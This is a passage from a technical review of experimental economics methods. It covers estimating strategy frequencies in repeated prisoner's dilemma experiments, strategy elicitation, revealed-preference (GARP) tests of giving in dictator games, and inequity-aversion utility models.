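| 4, 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% | 11% |
| 4, none | 42% | 19% | 40% | 16% |

(For the first entry, the article has 17 percent in its text and 29 percent in its table.) The "Stayed" and "Returned" figures come directly from the moves and don't depend on the list of candidate strategies. They support the main conclusion from the estimated shares that players were much more lenient where cooperation was possible in equilibrium and where a defection could have been an accident.

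Randomizing can look like a longer memory, so Fudenberg and colleagues also simulated generous TFT players. They found that their original list of strategies would classify these players as using tit-for-three-tats, which defects only after three defections in a row. Adding randomizing strategies to the list let them distinguish the two, and most of the leniency still appeared to come from longer memories. In a separate regression, they found that participants responded to what their partner had done two rounds earlier, except in the treatment without errors.

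The researchers then simulated how each strategy would do against the estimated mix of opponents. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats earned about 30 points per supergame and ALLD about 21, yet ALLD was the most common strategy, at 23 percent. Defecting is the best response for a player who expects everyone else to defect. A player who rarely cooperates may not find out that this expectation is wrong, so a large ALLD share doesn't show that the players preferred the outcome they got.

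Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues. They counted the replication as successful because they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. This criterion applies to a single effect and does not test the estimated shares of players using each strategy.

### The list of candidates

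Players whose strategy isn't on the list count toward whichever candidates come closest. Fudenberg and colleagues showed how much this can matter by applying a longer list to Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. For the treatment with R = 40 and δ = 3/4, the estimates were:

| Strategy | Original list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 11% | 11% |
| ALLC | 30% | 0% |
| GRIM | 27% | 4% |
| TFT | 33% | 21% |
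| Tit-for-two-tats | not included | 22% |
| Two rounds of defection after each defection | not included | 35% |
| Suspicious TFT | not included | 8% |

The later analysis assigns most of the supposed ALLC and GRIM players to strategies that the original list left out. Part of this change could come from the choice of data, because the later analysis used the last eight supergames of each session, while the original used all those that began after 110 rounds. The share of ALLD is the same in both columns, and in the other five treatments it differs by at most four percentage points. The estimates of how many people always defect are therefore much more robust than those of how the others cooperate.

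A longer list of candidate strategies isn't always better, because each addition makes it more likely that two of them prescribe the same moves in nearly all the histories that players reached. Researchers can also ask players to write down their strategies, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on such a list.

### Strategies that the data cannot separate

If every player in a session uses ALLC or GRIM and nobody errs, the two strategies produce identical play, and the likelihood depends only on the sum of their shares. A split of 70 and 30 percent fits as well as one of 10 and 90. The expectation-maximization algorithm will keep the ratio of the two shares it started with, because both strategies assign the same likelihood to each player's choices. Running it from several starting points can expose the problem, since the runs will produce different shares with the same likelihood.

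Whether the data can separate two strategies depends on the other players in the session. An ALLD partner quickly separates ALLC from GRIM, but separating TFT from GRIM requires a partner who defects and then cooperates. This may be why, in the treatment with R = 40 and δ = 3/4, the standard errors were 20 percentage points for GRIM and 19 for TFT, but 12 for ALLC. The combined share of the three strategies was 89 percent, with a standard error of 10 points, so the data can be used to estimate how many people were willing to cooperate much more precisely than what would have made them stop.

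Simulation can reveal such problems before an experiment begins. The researcher invents a population with known shares, generates moves in games of realistic length, and checks whether the method recovers the shares. Fudenberg and colleagues did this with 60 simulated players in each treatment and recovered every share to within 4 percentage points. They concluded that their data could detect strategies with a share of at least 5 percent but might miss rarer ones. This test was easier than the real problem because the simulated players all used strategies from the list and made practically no errors apart from the imposed reversals, while the real participants trembled about one time in ten.

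### When some players make more mistakes

Assuming the same ε for everyone can turn a careless or misclassified player into strong evidence for one strategy, because a mismatch counts equally against every player. In the earlier example, ALLD matches two more of the sixth participant's moves than TFT does, which makes it 245 times as likely as TFT at ε = 0.06. But if this participant uses ALLD, the tremble probability that best fits their moves is 12/25, or 0.48. At that value ALLD is only 1.17 times as likely, so the moves barely help in choosing between the two strategies.

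*Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2020) extended the method to let each player have their own tremble probability. Of 60 plausible specifications, the selected one let the distribution of trembles vary by strategy. Trembles might vary this way because some strategies are harder to follow, or because some candidate strategies only approximate what players do and the method counts every departure from a candidate as a tremble.

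The choice between common and individual trembles can have little effect on the estimated shares. When *Application* compares the two using data from all six of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments, no strategy's share changes by more than 4 percentage points. The common ε therefore seems to harm the classification of individual players more than these estimates of the population.

### Uncertainty about small shares

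In the treatment with R = 48 and δ = 3/4, the estimated share of ALLD was zero, and so was its standard error. Dal Bó and Fréchette bootstrapped their standard errors, which means they drew many new samples from the original one with replacement, repeated the estimation on each, and measured how much the results varied. If none of the 44 participants resembles an ALLD player, none of the new samples will contain one either. But if 5 percent of the population used ALLD, a sample of 44 would include no ALLD players about 10 percent of the time. The Bayesian estimate for the same share is 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which more realistically reflects the uncertainty in a sample of 44.

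The bootstrap should draw whole players rather than individual moves. A person's 25 moves all come from one strategy, and treating them as independent would make the shares look far more precise than they are. Fudenberg and colleagues drew whole players, with 100 bootstrap samples per treatment. Even this method may understate the uncertainty, because people in the same session play with and learn from one another, and each treatment had only two to four sessions.

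### Choosing between models

Adding a candidate can never lower the maximum likelihood, so researchers need some other way to decide whether it belongs on the list. Information criteria charge a penalty for each parameter. If lnL is the maximized log-likelihood, k the number of free parameters and n the number of observations, the Akaike and Bayesian criteria are

AIC = −2 lnL + 2k

BIC = −2 lnL + k × ln(n),

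and lower values are better. A new pure strategy adds one parameter when trembles are common to all players. It has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve the AIC. If 44 players make 25 moves each, it has to raise it by more than 3.5 to improve the BIC when n counts moves, and by more than 1.9 when n counts players. Dvorak counts moves. A third criterion in the package, the integrated classification likelihood, adds a further penalty when the model leaves it unclear which strategy individual players use.

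The package can shorten a list automatically by removing each strategy in turn and keeping the best reduced model if its criterion value is lower than the full model's. This handles redundant strategies well, but a strategy's removal shouldn't be read as evidence against it. If the data cannot distinguish ALLC from GRIM, dropping either one removes a parameter without lowering the likelihood, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

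Information criteria also rank only the models the researcher has tried. To check whether the best of them fits, Dvorak proposes a test that compares the number of times players chose each action in each state of a strategy with the number the model predicts. The package simulates many datasets from the fitted model to see how large a discrepancy could arise by chance. It can run the test separately for the players assigned to each strategy, which would help show whether an ALLD group, for example, contains many people who cooperate almost half the time.

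## Checking estimates against strategies that players write themselves

For one treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55 percent of participants used tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser (2015) estimated that 90 percent used semi-grim. Romero and Rosokha point out this discrepancy and attribute such differences to which candidate strategies are included in the estimation. The 55 percent estimate came from a list of pure strategies, whereas Breitmoser's list included strategies that randomize.

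Researchers can ask players for their strategies, an approach known as strategy elicitation, because fitting more models to the same moves may not show which strategies the players used. Players have little reason to describe their strategies carefully if their pay doesn't depend on the answer, so experimenters usually play the written strategy in the player's place and pay the player what it earns.

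### Plans with definite answers

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, divided each session into three phases. Participants first played ordinary supergames for about 20 minutes. For the next 20 minutes they still chose every move themselves, but they also wrote a plan by answering five questions about what to do in the first round and after cc, cd, dc and dd. After each supergame they saw what their plan would have done and could revise it. In the last phase, which sometimes began in the middle of a supergame, they could no longer change their plan, and it determined their moves for about 15 more supergames.

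The payoffs were the same as in the 2011 experiment, with R = 32 or 48. Participants could write 32 possible plans, and in each of the five treatments 57 to 80 percent of them wrote exactly ALLD, TFT or GRIM. ALLD was the most common plan at δ = 1/2 and R = 32, where 58 percent wrote it, and TFT was the most common at δ = 9/10, where 42 percent did.

In other sessions, participants could choose from a menu that included strategies with longer memories. Only two of the 126 participants in four menu treatments chose tit-for-two-tats, whereas its estimated share with the longer list of candidates was 22 percent in the 2011 treatment with R = 40 and δ = 3/4. None of the menu treatments had the same payoffs and continuation probability, but the difference is large enough to raise doubts about that estimate.

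The researchers also estimated the shares from participants' moves and compared them with the written plans. In the table, each cell gives the written share followed by the estimated share, in percent:

| Treatment | ALLD | TFT | GRIM | ALLC | Suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1/2, R = 48 | 29 / 27 | 22 / 13 | 42 / 48 | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| δ = 3/4, R = 32 | 59 / 48 | 12 / 13 | 13 / 10 | 2 / 0 | 13 / 28 |
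| δ = 3/4, R = 48 | 14 / 15 | 36 / 13 | 41 / 56 | 9 / 17 | none |
| δ = 9/10, R = 32 | 18 / 23 | 50 / 50 | 22 / 11 | 2 / 9 | 7 / 7 |

In the remaining treatment, ALLD made up 73 percent of the written strategies and an estimated 76 percent. The largest error was for TFT at δ = 3/4 and R = 48, where the estimate was 23 percentage points too low. The combined estimate for GRIM and ALLC was correspondingly too high, so the three strategies together had a share of 86 percent by either measure. Participants in this treatment cooperated in 77 percent of rounds after they began writing plans, so they rarely reached the histories after which these strategies act differently.

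Being asked for a plan might itself change how people play. To check this, Dal Bó and Fréchette used the participants in the 2011 experiment, who never wrote plans, as a comparison group. Four treatments were common to both experiments. The estimated effect on overall cooperation was an increase of 3 or 4 percentage points in three of them and a decrease of similar size in the fourth, and none of these effects was statistically significant. Some of the estimates are imprecise, however, and with R = 48 the data don't rule out a change of 10 points.

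### Rules that can randomize

The five questions allowed only definite answers, so they couldn't show whether people randomize. Romero and Rosokha had participants set each of the five cooperation probabilities with a slider from 0 to 100, which allowed 101^5 strategies, or about 10.5 billion. The continuation probability was 0.95, so supergames lasted 20 rounds on average. The 124 participants, who had all passed a quiz on the instructions, played 60 supergames. They chose their own moves in the first ten. In the next ten, they saw the move their rules prescribed and could override it. In the last 40, their rules determined every move, and they could revise the rules once, halfway through.

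In the final 20 supergames, 83 of the 124 strategies (67 percent) involved randomizing. Romero and Rosokha call these mixed strategies, but the computer drew a new random number every round, which makes them behavior strategies. Another 37 (30 percent) were exactly TFT, GRIM or ALLD.

A clustering algorithm sorted the strategies into eight groups. The table gives the cooperation probabilities, in percent, of the most representative strategy in each:

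| Group | Players | First round | After cc | After cd | After dc | After dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 27 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| GRIM | 24 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed TFT | 21 | 100 | 95 | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Similar after every history | 16 | 44 | 42 | 35 | 41 | 32 |
| ALLD | 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed GRIM, low opening | 9 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed GRIM, even opening | 8 | 48 | 77 | 11 | 39 | 3 |
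| Suspicious TFT | 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

(The published counts add up to 123 rather than 124.)

Nobody wrote a semi-grim strategy, which the researchers defined as always cooperating after cc, always defecting after dd, and cooperating with the same intermediate probability after cd and dc. Even when they relaxed this strict definition to allow deviations of up to 25 percentage points, only ten participants qualified as semi-grim without also qualifying as GRIM. People who randomized after cd and dc usually cooperated more often after dc, as a TFT player would. The researchers note that the semi-grim equilibrium is close to GRIM with their payoffs, so semi-grim may be more common in other games.

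The slider may have encouraged randomizing, since 99 of its 101 positions produce a random choice. Participants who wanted strategies with a longer memory may also have randomized as a substitute. In later sessions, Romero and Rosokha therefore asked participants to choose between a definite and a random rule before setting any probability, and let rules depend on up to eight previous rounds. At the same continuation probability, 53 percent of the strategies still randomized, but the average amount of randomness in the moves fell by half.

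Such randomizing is hard to detect from moves alone. In the last 20 supergames of the main sessions, 69 percent of the records matched one of five pure strategies exactly, although two-thirds of the strategies randomized. Cooperation rates, both overall and after each of cc, cd, dc and dd, were also close to those in the researchers' earlier experiment, where participants could write only pure strategies.

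### Why the model found semi-grim

Romero and Rosokha had both the moves and the strategies, so they could test the mixture models directly. With the 20 pure strategies of Fudenberg and colleagues, they estimated shares of 41 percent for TFT, 22 percent for ALLD and 21 percent for GRIM. These estimates identified the main strategies but did not capture the randomizing. The TFT and mixed TFT groups together made up 39 percent of participants, so the estimated TFT share seems to include most of the mixed TFT players.

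Breitmoser's list of six types gave a more misleading result. The model estimated that semi-grim was the most common type, at 35 percent, though no player had written that strategy. The players it classified as semi-grim came from five of the eight groups, with the largest number from the GRIM group.

One reason is that this model ignores the first round, so a single type can include players who open with cooperation and players who open with defection. Another is that rounds after cd and dc each made up only about 10 percent of play. Semi-grim fits the common histories, cc and dd, and has an adjustable probability α for the two rare ones. The estimate of α was 0.17 (standard error 0.12), which is compatible with the 0.3 that Breitmoser had proposed, but also with zero, where semi-grim and GRIM are identical after the first round.

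What a type means can also depend on which other types are on the list. One of Breitmoser's types, a generalized GRIM, always cooperates after cc and cooperates with one fixed probability after every other history. When Romero and Rosokha followed his procedure for shortening the list, two other types dropped out, and the estimate of that probability fell from 0.24 to 0.025. Only two participants belonged to this type both before and after the change.

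A list based on the strategies players wrote fit the moves better than Breitmoser's did. But a researcher with only the moves would not have known to try it, and could not have told from the original estimates that semi-grim was absent.

### The case for semi-grim

Backhaus and Breitmoser respond that the misclassification arose because many participants used strategies that weren't on the list. To test their own method, they simulated groups of 50 players who used pure strategies in the proportions that earlier studies had estimated. The method misclassified these groups as semi-grim players in fewer than 2 percent of runs. This is reassuring if real players use the pure strategies on the list, but it doesn't show how the method would perform if many used other strategies, such as mixed TFT.

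Their main evidence is almost 145,000 decisions in ordinary play, from the 12 experiments mentioned earlier. The researchers designed the test to favor pure strategies. For each of the 32 treatments, they tried 27 models that combined different sets of pure strategies, sometimes with a random opening, and different assumptions about how players switch between them. They kept the best model for each treatment, which meant choosing among 27^32 (about 10^46) combinations, and imposed no penalty for the search.

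The alternative was a single model in which each player uses either ALLD or one of two memory-one behavior strategies. It fit better by 717 points on the information criterion in the first halves of sessions and by 1,660 in the second halves, even though the criterion penalized it for all 13 of its parameters.

Cooperation after cd is especially hard to explain with pure strategies. Participants cooperated in about a third of these rounds, but ALLD, TFT and GRIM all prescribe defection there, and a tremble rate of 10 percent is much too low to account for that much cooperation. ALLC and lenient strategies prescribe cooperation after cd, but studies that restrict players to pure strategies have usually found few people who use them.

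Backhaus and Breitmoser also looked for individuals whose choices after each history differed significantly from a coin toss. Among participants with at least five decisions after a given history in the second half of their session, 861 of 937 met this standard after cc, but only 141 of 448 did after cd. The 448 participants are not a random sample, however, because a GRIM player reaches cd at most once per supergame unless they tremble, whereas someone who keeps cooperating with a defector reaches it repeatedly.

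Simplifying a general model and extending a simple one both led to the same three types of player. Defectors nearly always defect. Strong and cautious cooperators both play semi-grim after the first round, but strong cooperators are more likely to cooperate in the first round. As the continuation probability rises, defectors become less common, and eventually strong cooperators outnumber cautious ones. The estimated shares of TFT and GRIM, by contrast, vary between treatments without an obvious pattern. The paper argues that it would be a strange coincidence if such variable mixes of pure strategies kept producing nearly the same average behavior.

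Their classification of individuals is less persuasive. When they considered only pure strategies, GRIM was the best fit for 22 percent of participants and TFT for 21 percent. When they added two semi-grim strategies with fixed probabilities, these shares fell to 5 and 8 percent, and semi-grim accounted for 61 percent. But they assumed that players of pure strategies tremble only 1 percent of the time, whereas the estimates from the 2011 experiment ranged from 3 to 14 percent. At a tremble rate of 3 percent, the semi-grim share was 52 percent, and a higher rate might reduce it further. Their comparison of whole populations doesn't have this weakness, because there they estimated the tremble rate from the data.

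Heller and Tubul (2023) calculated each person's cooperation rates from ordinary play and grouped people with similar rates, without using a list of candidate strategies. According to Backhaus and Breitmoser, one of the five resulting groups always defected, and the other four were closer to semi-grim than to any pure strategy.

The earlier simulation of coin tosses casts doubt on the number of groups, and pooling treatments in which people behave differently can inflate that number further. Both are weaker objections to the finding that cooperators randomize. Small samples can also make a random strategy look pure. Someone who cooperates after cd with probability 0.3 and makes only four such decisions has a 24 percent chance of defecting every time.

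### How commitment may change the strategy

Backhaus and Breitmoser also question whether written strategies are the right standard. People may prefer simple rules because their consequences are easier to work out. A rule used in many supergames also spreads risk over hundreds of rounds. In their example, a slightly risk-averse person would not pay $4 for an even chance of winning $10, but would pay up to $99.35 for 20 such chances together. Someone who plays cautiously from round to round might therefore write a riskier rule.

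This argument assumes that people consider each round separately when they choose their own moves. Earnings in ordinary play also add up over the session, so a player who thought about the total would already account for this spreading of risk.

Commitment has another effect that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. A player who has just lost points to a defector may be tempted to forgive, since punishment can prolong the conflict, but a binding rule carries out the punishment anyway. The two authors note that commitment favors strategies such as TFT for this kind of reason, and that nobody yet knows how to measure the resulting bias.

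In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, cooperation after cd fell from 35 percent when participants chose their own moves to 27 percent when their rules proposed them. It then fell to 17 percent in the first 20 supergames with binding rules and 12 percent in the last 20. Commitment may explain part of this decline, but some of it happened before the rules became binding. Romero and Rosokha suggest that learning and more careful thought may also have contributed.

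Participants were learning during this period. Only 8 of the 38 who had a pure strategy when the rules first became binding changed it at the next opportunity, compared with 67 of the 84 whose strategies randomized. Changes that reduced randomness were twice as common as changes that increased it. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that writing plans that were not yet binding had no significant effect on cooperation after cd, though their estimates for this history are imprecise.

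The two kinds of evidence may also describe different things. Backhaus and Breitmoser regard a behavior strategy as an outside observer's best available description of decisions that each player considers deliberate, and they don't claim that people consciously randomize. For example, a player might forgive a defection early in a supergame but not later, or forgive only partners who had cooperated for a long time. A memory-one model would treat these choices as random. If the experimenter then asked for a single response to every cd, the same player might write "defect" without having followed that rule before.

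## Testing whether giving fits any consistent preference

We can estimate someone's strategy correctly without knowing why they follow it. The dictator game makes motives easier to study because the dictator doesn't have to consider future rounds or predict how the recipient will respond. But a single decision reveals little about the dictator's preferences, since many preferences could explain a gift of $2 out of $10.

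*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) varied the price of giving, which is the number of points the dictator gives up for each point the recipient gains. For example, if the dictator divides 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on, the price is one half. A researcher can use several such decisions at different prices to check whether a person's choices are consistent with each other before assuming any formula for their utility.

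### The consistency test

A dictator is like a shopper with a fixed income and two goods to buy, which are the dictator's own payoff and the recipient's. If the dictator chooses allocation A when they could have afforded B, A is directly revealed preferred to B. The preference is strict if B would have left some income unspent. A is indirectly revealed preferred to Z if a chain of direct preferences links them, for example A over B and B over Z.

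The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or indirectly, then B is not strictly directly revealed preferred to A. The following two choices violate it:

| Decision | Price of own payoff | Price of other's payoff | Income | Choice (own, other) | Cost of the other decision's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | (2, 5) | 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 |
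| 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | (5, 2) | 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9 |

In each decision, the player could have chosen the other allocation and had 3 units of income left over. The first choice therefore implies that the player strictly prefers (2, 5) to the other allocation, and the second implies the opposite.

Under Afriat's theorem, as stated in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025), a set of choices from linear budgets satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes it. This means that each choice gives at least as much utility as any other allocation available within the budget. Without the requirement that utility be increasing, any set of choices could be rationalized by assuming that the person is indifferent between all allocations.

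GARP is an all-or-nothing test, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they multiply every income by a number e between 0 and 1 before working out what the player could have afforded. The index is the highest e at which no violation remains. In the example, the reduced income is 12e and each alternative costs 9, so the contradiction remains if e is above 0.75. At e = 0.75, each alternative costs exactly the reduced income, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 0.75, which means roughly that the player wasted up to a quarter of their income by choosing inconsistently.

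### What dictators chose

Andreoni and Miller's participants were 176 economics students. In four sessions they made eight decisions each, and in the fifth they made 11. The researchers then carried out one randomly chosen decision for each participant, at $0.10 per point. On average, participants passed on more of their tokens when giving was cheaper (only the fifth session included the prices 4 and 1/4):

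| Price of giving | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens passed on | 9% | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% | 32% | 37% |

Of the 176 participants, 158 satisfied GARP, so the sensible averages were not hiding widespread inconsistency among individuals. For 14 of the other 18, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed every violation. Only three participants had a consistency index below 0.95, a conventional threshold with no special theoretical justification.

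Many participants also fit a simple utility function exactly. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same payoff, and 11 gave each token to whoever would earn more points from it. The researchers assigned the rest to whichever of these patterns was closest. In the table, the last two columns show what each type would choose in the two decisions of the earlier example:

| Type | Maximizes | Exact fit | Closest fit | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
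|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | 40 | 43 | (12, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Equal-split | The smaller payoff | 25 | 28.5 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Efficiency-minded | The sum of payoffs | 11 | 28.5 | (12, 0) | (0, 12) |

The halves come from one participant who was equally close to two types. In decision 1, a selfish player and an efficiency-minded one make the same choice, so a researcher can distinguish them only by including decisions in which giving is cheap.

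### How hard the test is to pass

Passing the test means little if the budgets offer few chances to fail. Two budget lines that never cross, for example, cannot produce a violation. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power by how often simulated people who choose at random would fail it. They pick each point on a budget line with equal probability, a model that *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces to Becker (1962).

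Random choosers violated GARP 78 percent of the time with Andreoni and Miller's eight budgets and 95 percent of the time with 11. If all 176 participants had chosen at random, about 143 would have violated it, but only 18 did. Selfish participants make this result look somewhat better than it is, because someone who always keeps everything cannot violate GARP. But even among the 136 who were not perfectly selfish, only 13 percent violated it.

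Uniform randomness may be too easy a benchmark, since careless people don't necessarily choose that way. Andreoni and Miller also simulated participants by drawing each choice from those that real participants had made on the same budget. Of these simulated participants, 76 percent failed the consistency test with eight budgets and 86 percent failed with 11, so the popularity of certain choices doesn't by itself explain the real participants' consistency.

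Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, made the test much harder. Each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates chose points on 50 randomly generated budget lines, using a mouse and a graph on a computer screen. The researchers treated allocations within one token of each other as identical, to allow for imprecise clicking. The two experiments compare as follows:

| | Andreoni and Miller | Fisman and colleagues |
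|---|---|---|
| Participants | 176 | 76 |
| Decisions each | 8 or 11 | 50 |
| Participants who violated GARP | 10% | 89% |
| Participants with an index below 0.95 | 2% | 46% |
| Random choosers who violated GARP | 78% or 95% | 100% |

Only eight of the Berkeley students had no violations, and all eight always kept everything. The others may still have had stable preferences, because 50 decisions give even a careful person many chances to make a mistake. To provide a benchmark for the students' average index, Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, whose index averaged 0.60. Only 12 of the simulated choosers scored above 0.90, compared with 54 of the 76 students. Five students scored below the random average, so a consistent preference describes most of the group but not everyone.

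The same simulations show why interpreting an index requires knowing the number of decisions. With only eight random budgets, random choosers averaged 0.91, so that score is almost no evidence of consistency in the first experiment, although it is strong evidence in the second.

One bad choice can also lower the index a great deal, because it depends on the worst violation. Houtman and Maks's measure instead counts the choices in the largest set that satisfies GARP. One student scored 0.72 on the index, but at least 47 of their 50 choices were consistent with one another. The Houtman-Maks measure distinguishes a few large mistakes from general inconsistency, though it also discards choices whose violations are trivial.

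*Are consumers rational* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof by taking random behavior as the null hypothesis. A person counts as approximately maximizing utility only if their choices are consistent enough to reject that hypothesis. Researchers have also applied GARP and the random-choice benchmark to language models, as in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023).

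### Fitting a utility function

Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits consistent choices, but usually many do. To summarize a person's preferences in a few numbers, or to predict choices at new prices, researchers add a formula. Both experiments used the constant-elasticity function

U = [a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on the dictator's own payoff and ρ describes how readily the dictator trades one payoff for the other. At a price of giving p, the function is highest when

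other/own = [(1 − a)/(a × p)]^(1/(1 − ρ)).

A 1 percent increase in the price of giving lowers the ratio of the recipient's payoff to the dictator's by about 1/(1 − ρ) percent. As ρ approaches 1, the two payoffs become perfect substitutes, and a dictator who weights them equally gives everything to whoever gains more. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the dictator comes to care only about the smaller payoff. At ρ = 0, the dictator spends a fixed fraction of every budget on giving, whatever the price. When ρ is positive, the fraction spent on giving falls as the price rises. When ρ is negative, it rises with the price because the dictator makes up for the recipient's disadvantage. Selfish players put all the weight on their own payoff (a = 1).

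Andreoni and Miller estimated the function for each of the three groups that only approximately fit a type. Their estimates imply the following shares of tokens passed on:

| Group | a | ρ | Price 1/3 | Price 1 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.76 | 0.62 | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| Nearly equal-split | 0.65 | −0.35 | 32% | 38% | 45% |
| Nearly efficiency-minded | 0.58 | 0.67 | 78% | 28% | 4% |

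The weight *a* alone doesn't measure selfishness, because when ρ is high, a small difference in weights has a large effect on the choice. The first two groups have fairly similar weights, yet one gives about eight times as much as the other at a price of 1.

Fisman and colleagues had enough data to estimate both parameters for each person. They excluded students who were almost entirely selfish or had an index below 0.80, which left 45. Of these, 24 had a clearly positive ρ and responded to prices in a way that raised total payoffs, 16 had a clearly negative ρ and responded in a way that reduced differences in payoffs, and five had a ρ close to zero. Andreoni and Miller, by contrast, found that more participants favored equal splits than favored higher total payoffs. People varied widely in both experiments, but the experiments differed in their participants, budgets and methods of classification,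 so the results don't establish which concern is more common.

The published version of *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007) adds budgets for three people. These separate a dictator's willingness to give from how the dictator trades off the payoffs of two others, a tradeoff that a two-person game cannot reveal.

Andreoni and Miller also used their estimates to predict behavior in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment with 200 rounds and randomly assigned partners. Participants cooperated 20 percent of the time, within the predicted range of 6 to 22 percent. The range is wide because the nearly efficiency-minded group should have been indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In public goods games, the predictions were roughly right for first-round contributions but too high for the last round.

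### Different motives behind the same choices

A purely selfish player passes the test perfectly, so a high index is not evidence of altruism. It is not evidence of indifference to the recipient either, because a spiteful player who likes to see the recipient get less will also keep every token, making the same choices on these budgets as a selfish player.

Andreoni and Miller added decisions in which both payoffs rose or fell together, to test whether participants would give up their own money to reduce someone else's. The ordinary budgets could not reveal this motive. Participants in the fifth session were given a fixed division, such as 10 tokens for the participant and 130 for the recipient, and chose how many cents each token would be worth, from 0 to 10. At 10 cents, the participant would earn $1 and the recipient $13. A selfish or altruistic participant should choose the maximum every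 time. Eight of the 34 participants chose less at least once, and 71 percent of the reductions came in the two decisions where the recipient was ahead. The Fehr-Schmidt model of inequity aversion has a separate parameter for this dislike of being behind.

A dictator who chooses equal payoffs every time may care about whoever has less, or may be following a rule. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov in which people feel psychological discomfort when they give less than a social norm requires. The discomfort depends on the size of the shortfall and on how strongly the person is inclined to follow rules. If the norm is an equal split, a committed rule follower chooses (4, 4) in both decisions of the earlier example, as does someone who cares only about the smaller payoff. More budgets of this kind would not distinguish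 the two as long as the rule stays the same.

Someone following a rule of thumb can appear to have an equally consistent preference. In the experiment by Fisman and colleagues, someone who clicked on the middle of every line would spend half of each budget on each person. Their choices would satisfy GARP and fit the constant-elasticity function perfectly, with a = 0.5 and ρ = 0. The five students whose estimated ρ was closest to zero all had an a between 0.50 and 0.53. They may have valued the two payoffs this way, or they may have clicked near the middle because it was easy.

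Changing the circumstances while holding the payoffs fixed can help distinguish people who follow a rule or care about appearances from people who care only about the two players' payoffs. Andreoni and Miller's participants gave away 23 percent when the price of giving was 1. They cite two experiments with stricter "double-blind" anonymity, in which average giving was only 9 and 15 percent. If dictators cared only about the two payoffs, greater anonymity should have made no difference, but the experiments had different participants, so comparing them can't establish what caused the gap.

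Another approach is to test narrower theories. Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen (2014), in *Testing Motives for Charitable Giving*, derived revealed-preference tests for several models of why people donate and applied them to a single experiment. Models in which people compare their consumption or donations with those of others explained the choices better than the standard model of impure altruism, in which people value both the good their gift does and the act of giving. Such tests can rank the motives a researcher includes but can't detect others, just as a mixture model can't detect a strategy missing from its list of candidates.

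## Estimating inequity aversion and other concerns about outcomes

Some of Andreoni and Miller's participants gave up money of their own to reduce the payoff of a recipient who was ahead of them. The constant-elasticity function can't explain this, because it always rises with both payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function that can. For a player who receives x while one other person receives y,

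U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

A player loses α units of utility for each point they are behind and β for each point they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind lowers utility at least as much as being ahead by the same amount (α ≥ β), and that β is at least 0 and below 1. Someone with β above 1 would throw away points to reduce their lead. With more than two players, the model averages these losses over all the other players.

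Collecting terms gives a utility of (1 − β)x + βy for a player who is ahead and (1 + α)x − αy for one who is behind. An inequity-averse player therefore puts a positive weight on the other person's payoff when ahead (β) and a negative weight on it when behind (−α).

### Choices on which the models differ

*ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) assumes that players care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For a given payoff to themselves, they prefer an equal share. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) lets the weights on the other person's payoff be positive or negative, and concludes that people care more about raising payoffs, especially low ones, than about reducing differences between them. For larger groups, its model combines a player's own payoff with the group's lowest payoff and total payoff.

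The table compares the three models, assuming that α and β are positive in the Fehr-Schmidt model and that all the weights are positive in the Charness-Rabin model:

| Choice | Fehr-Schmidt | Bolton-Ockenfels | Charness-Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player gets $8; other gets $8 or $12 | $8 | $8 | $12 |
| Player gets $10; two others get $10 each, or $4 and $16 | $10 each | Indifferent | $10 each |
| Gift out of $20 to one other person | $0 or $10 | Anything from $0 to $10 | $0, $10 or $20 |

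Someone who chooses $12 for the other person in the first row must put positive weight on that person's payoff when behind, so α is negative. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is not negative, but their formula can still describe the choice. The second row is a better test of Bolton and Ockenfels's model, because under that model the player has no reason to prefer either division between the other two, whatever the parameters.

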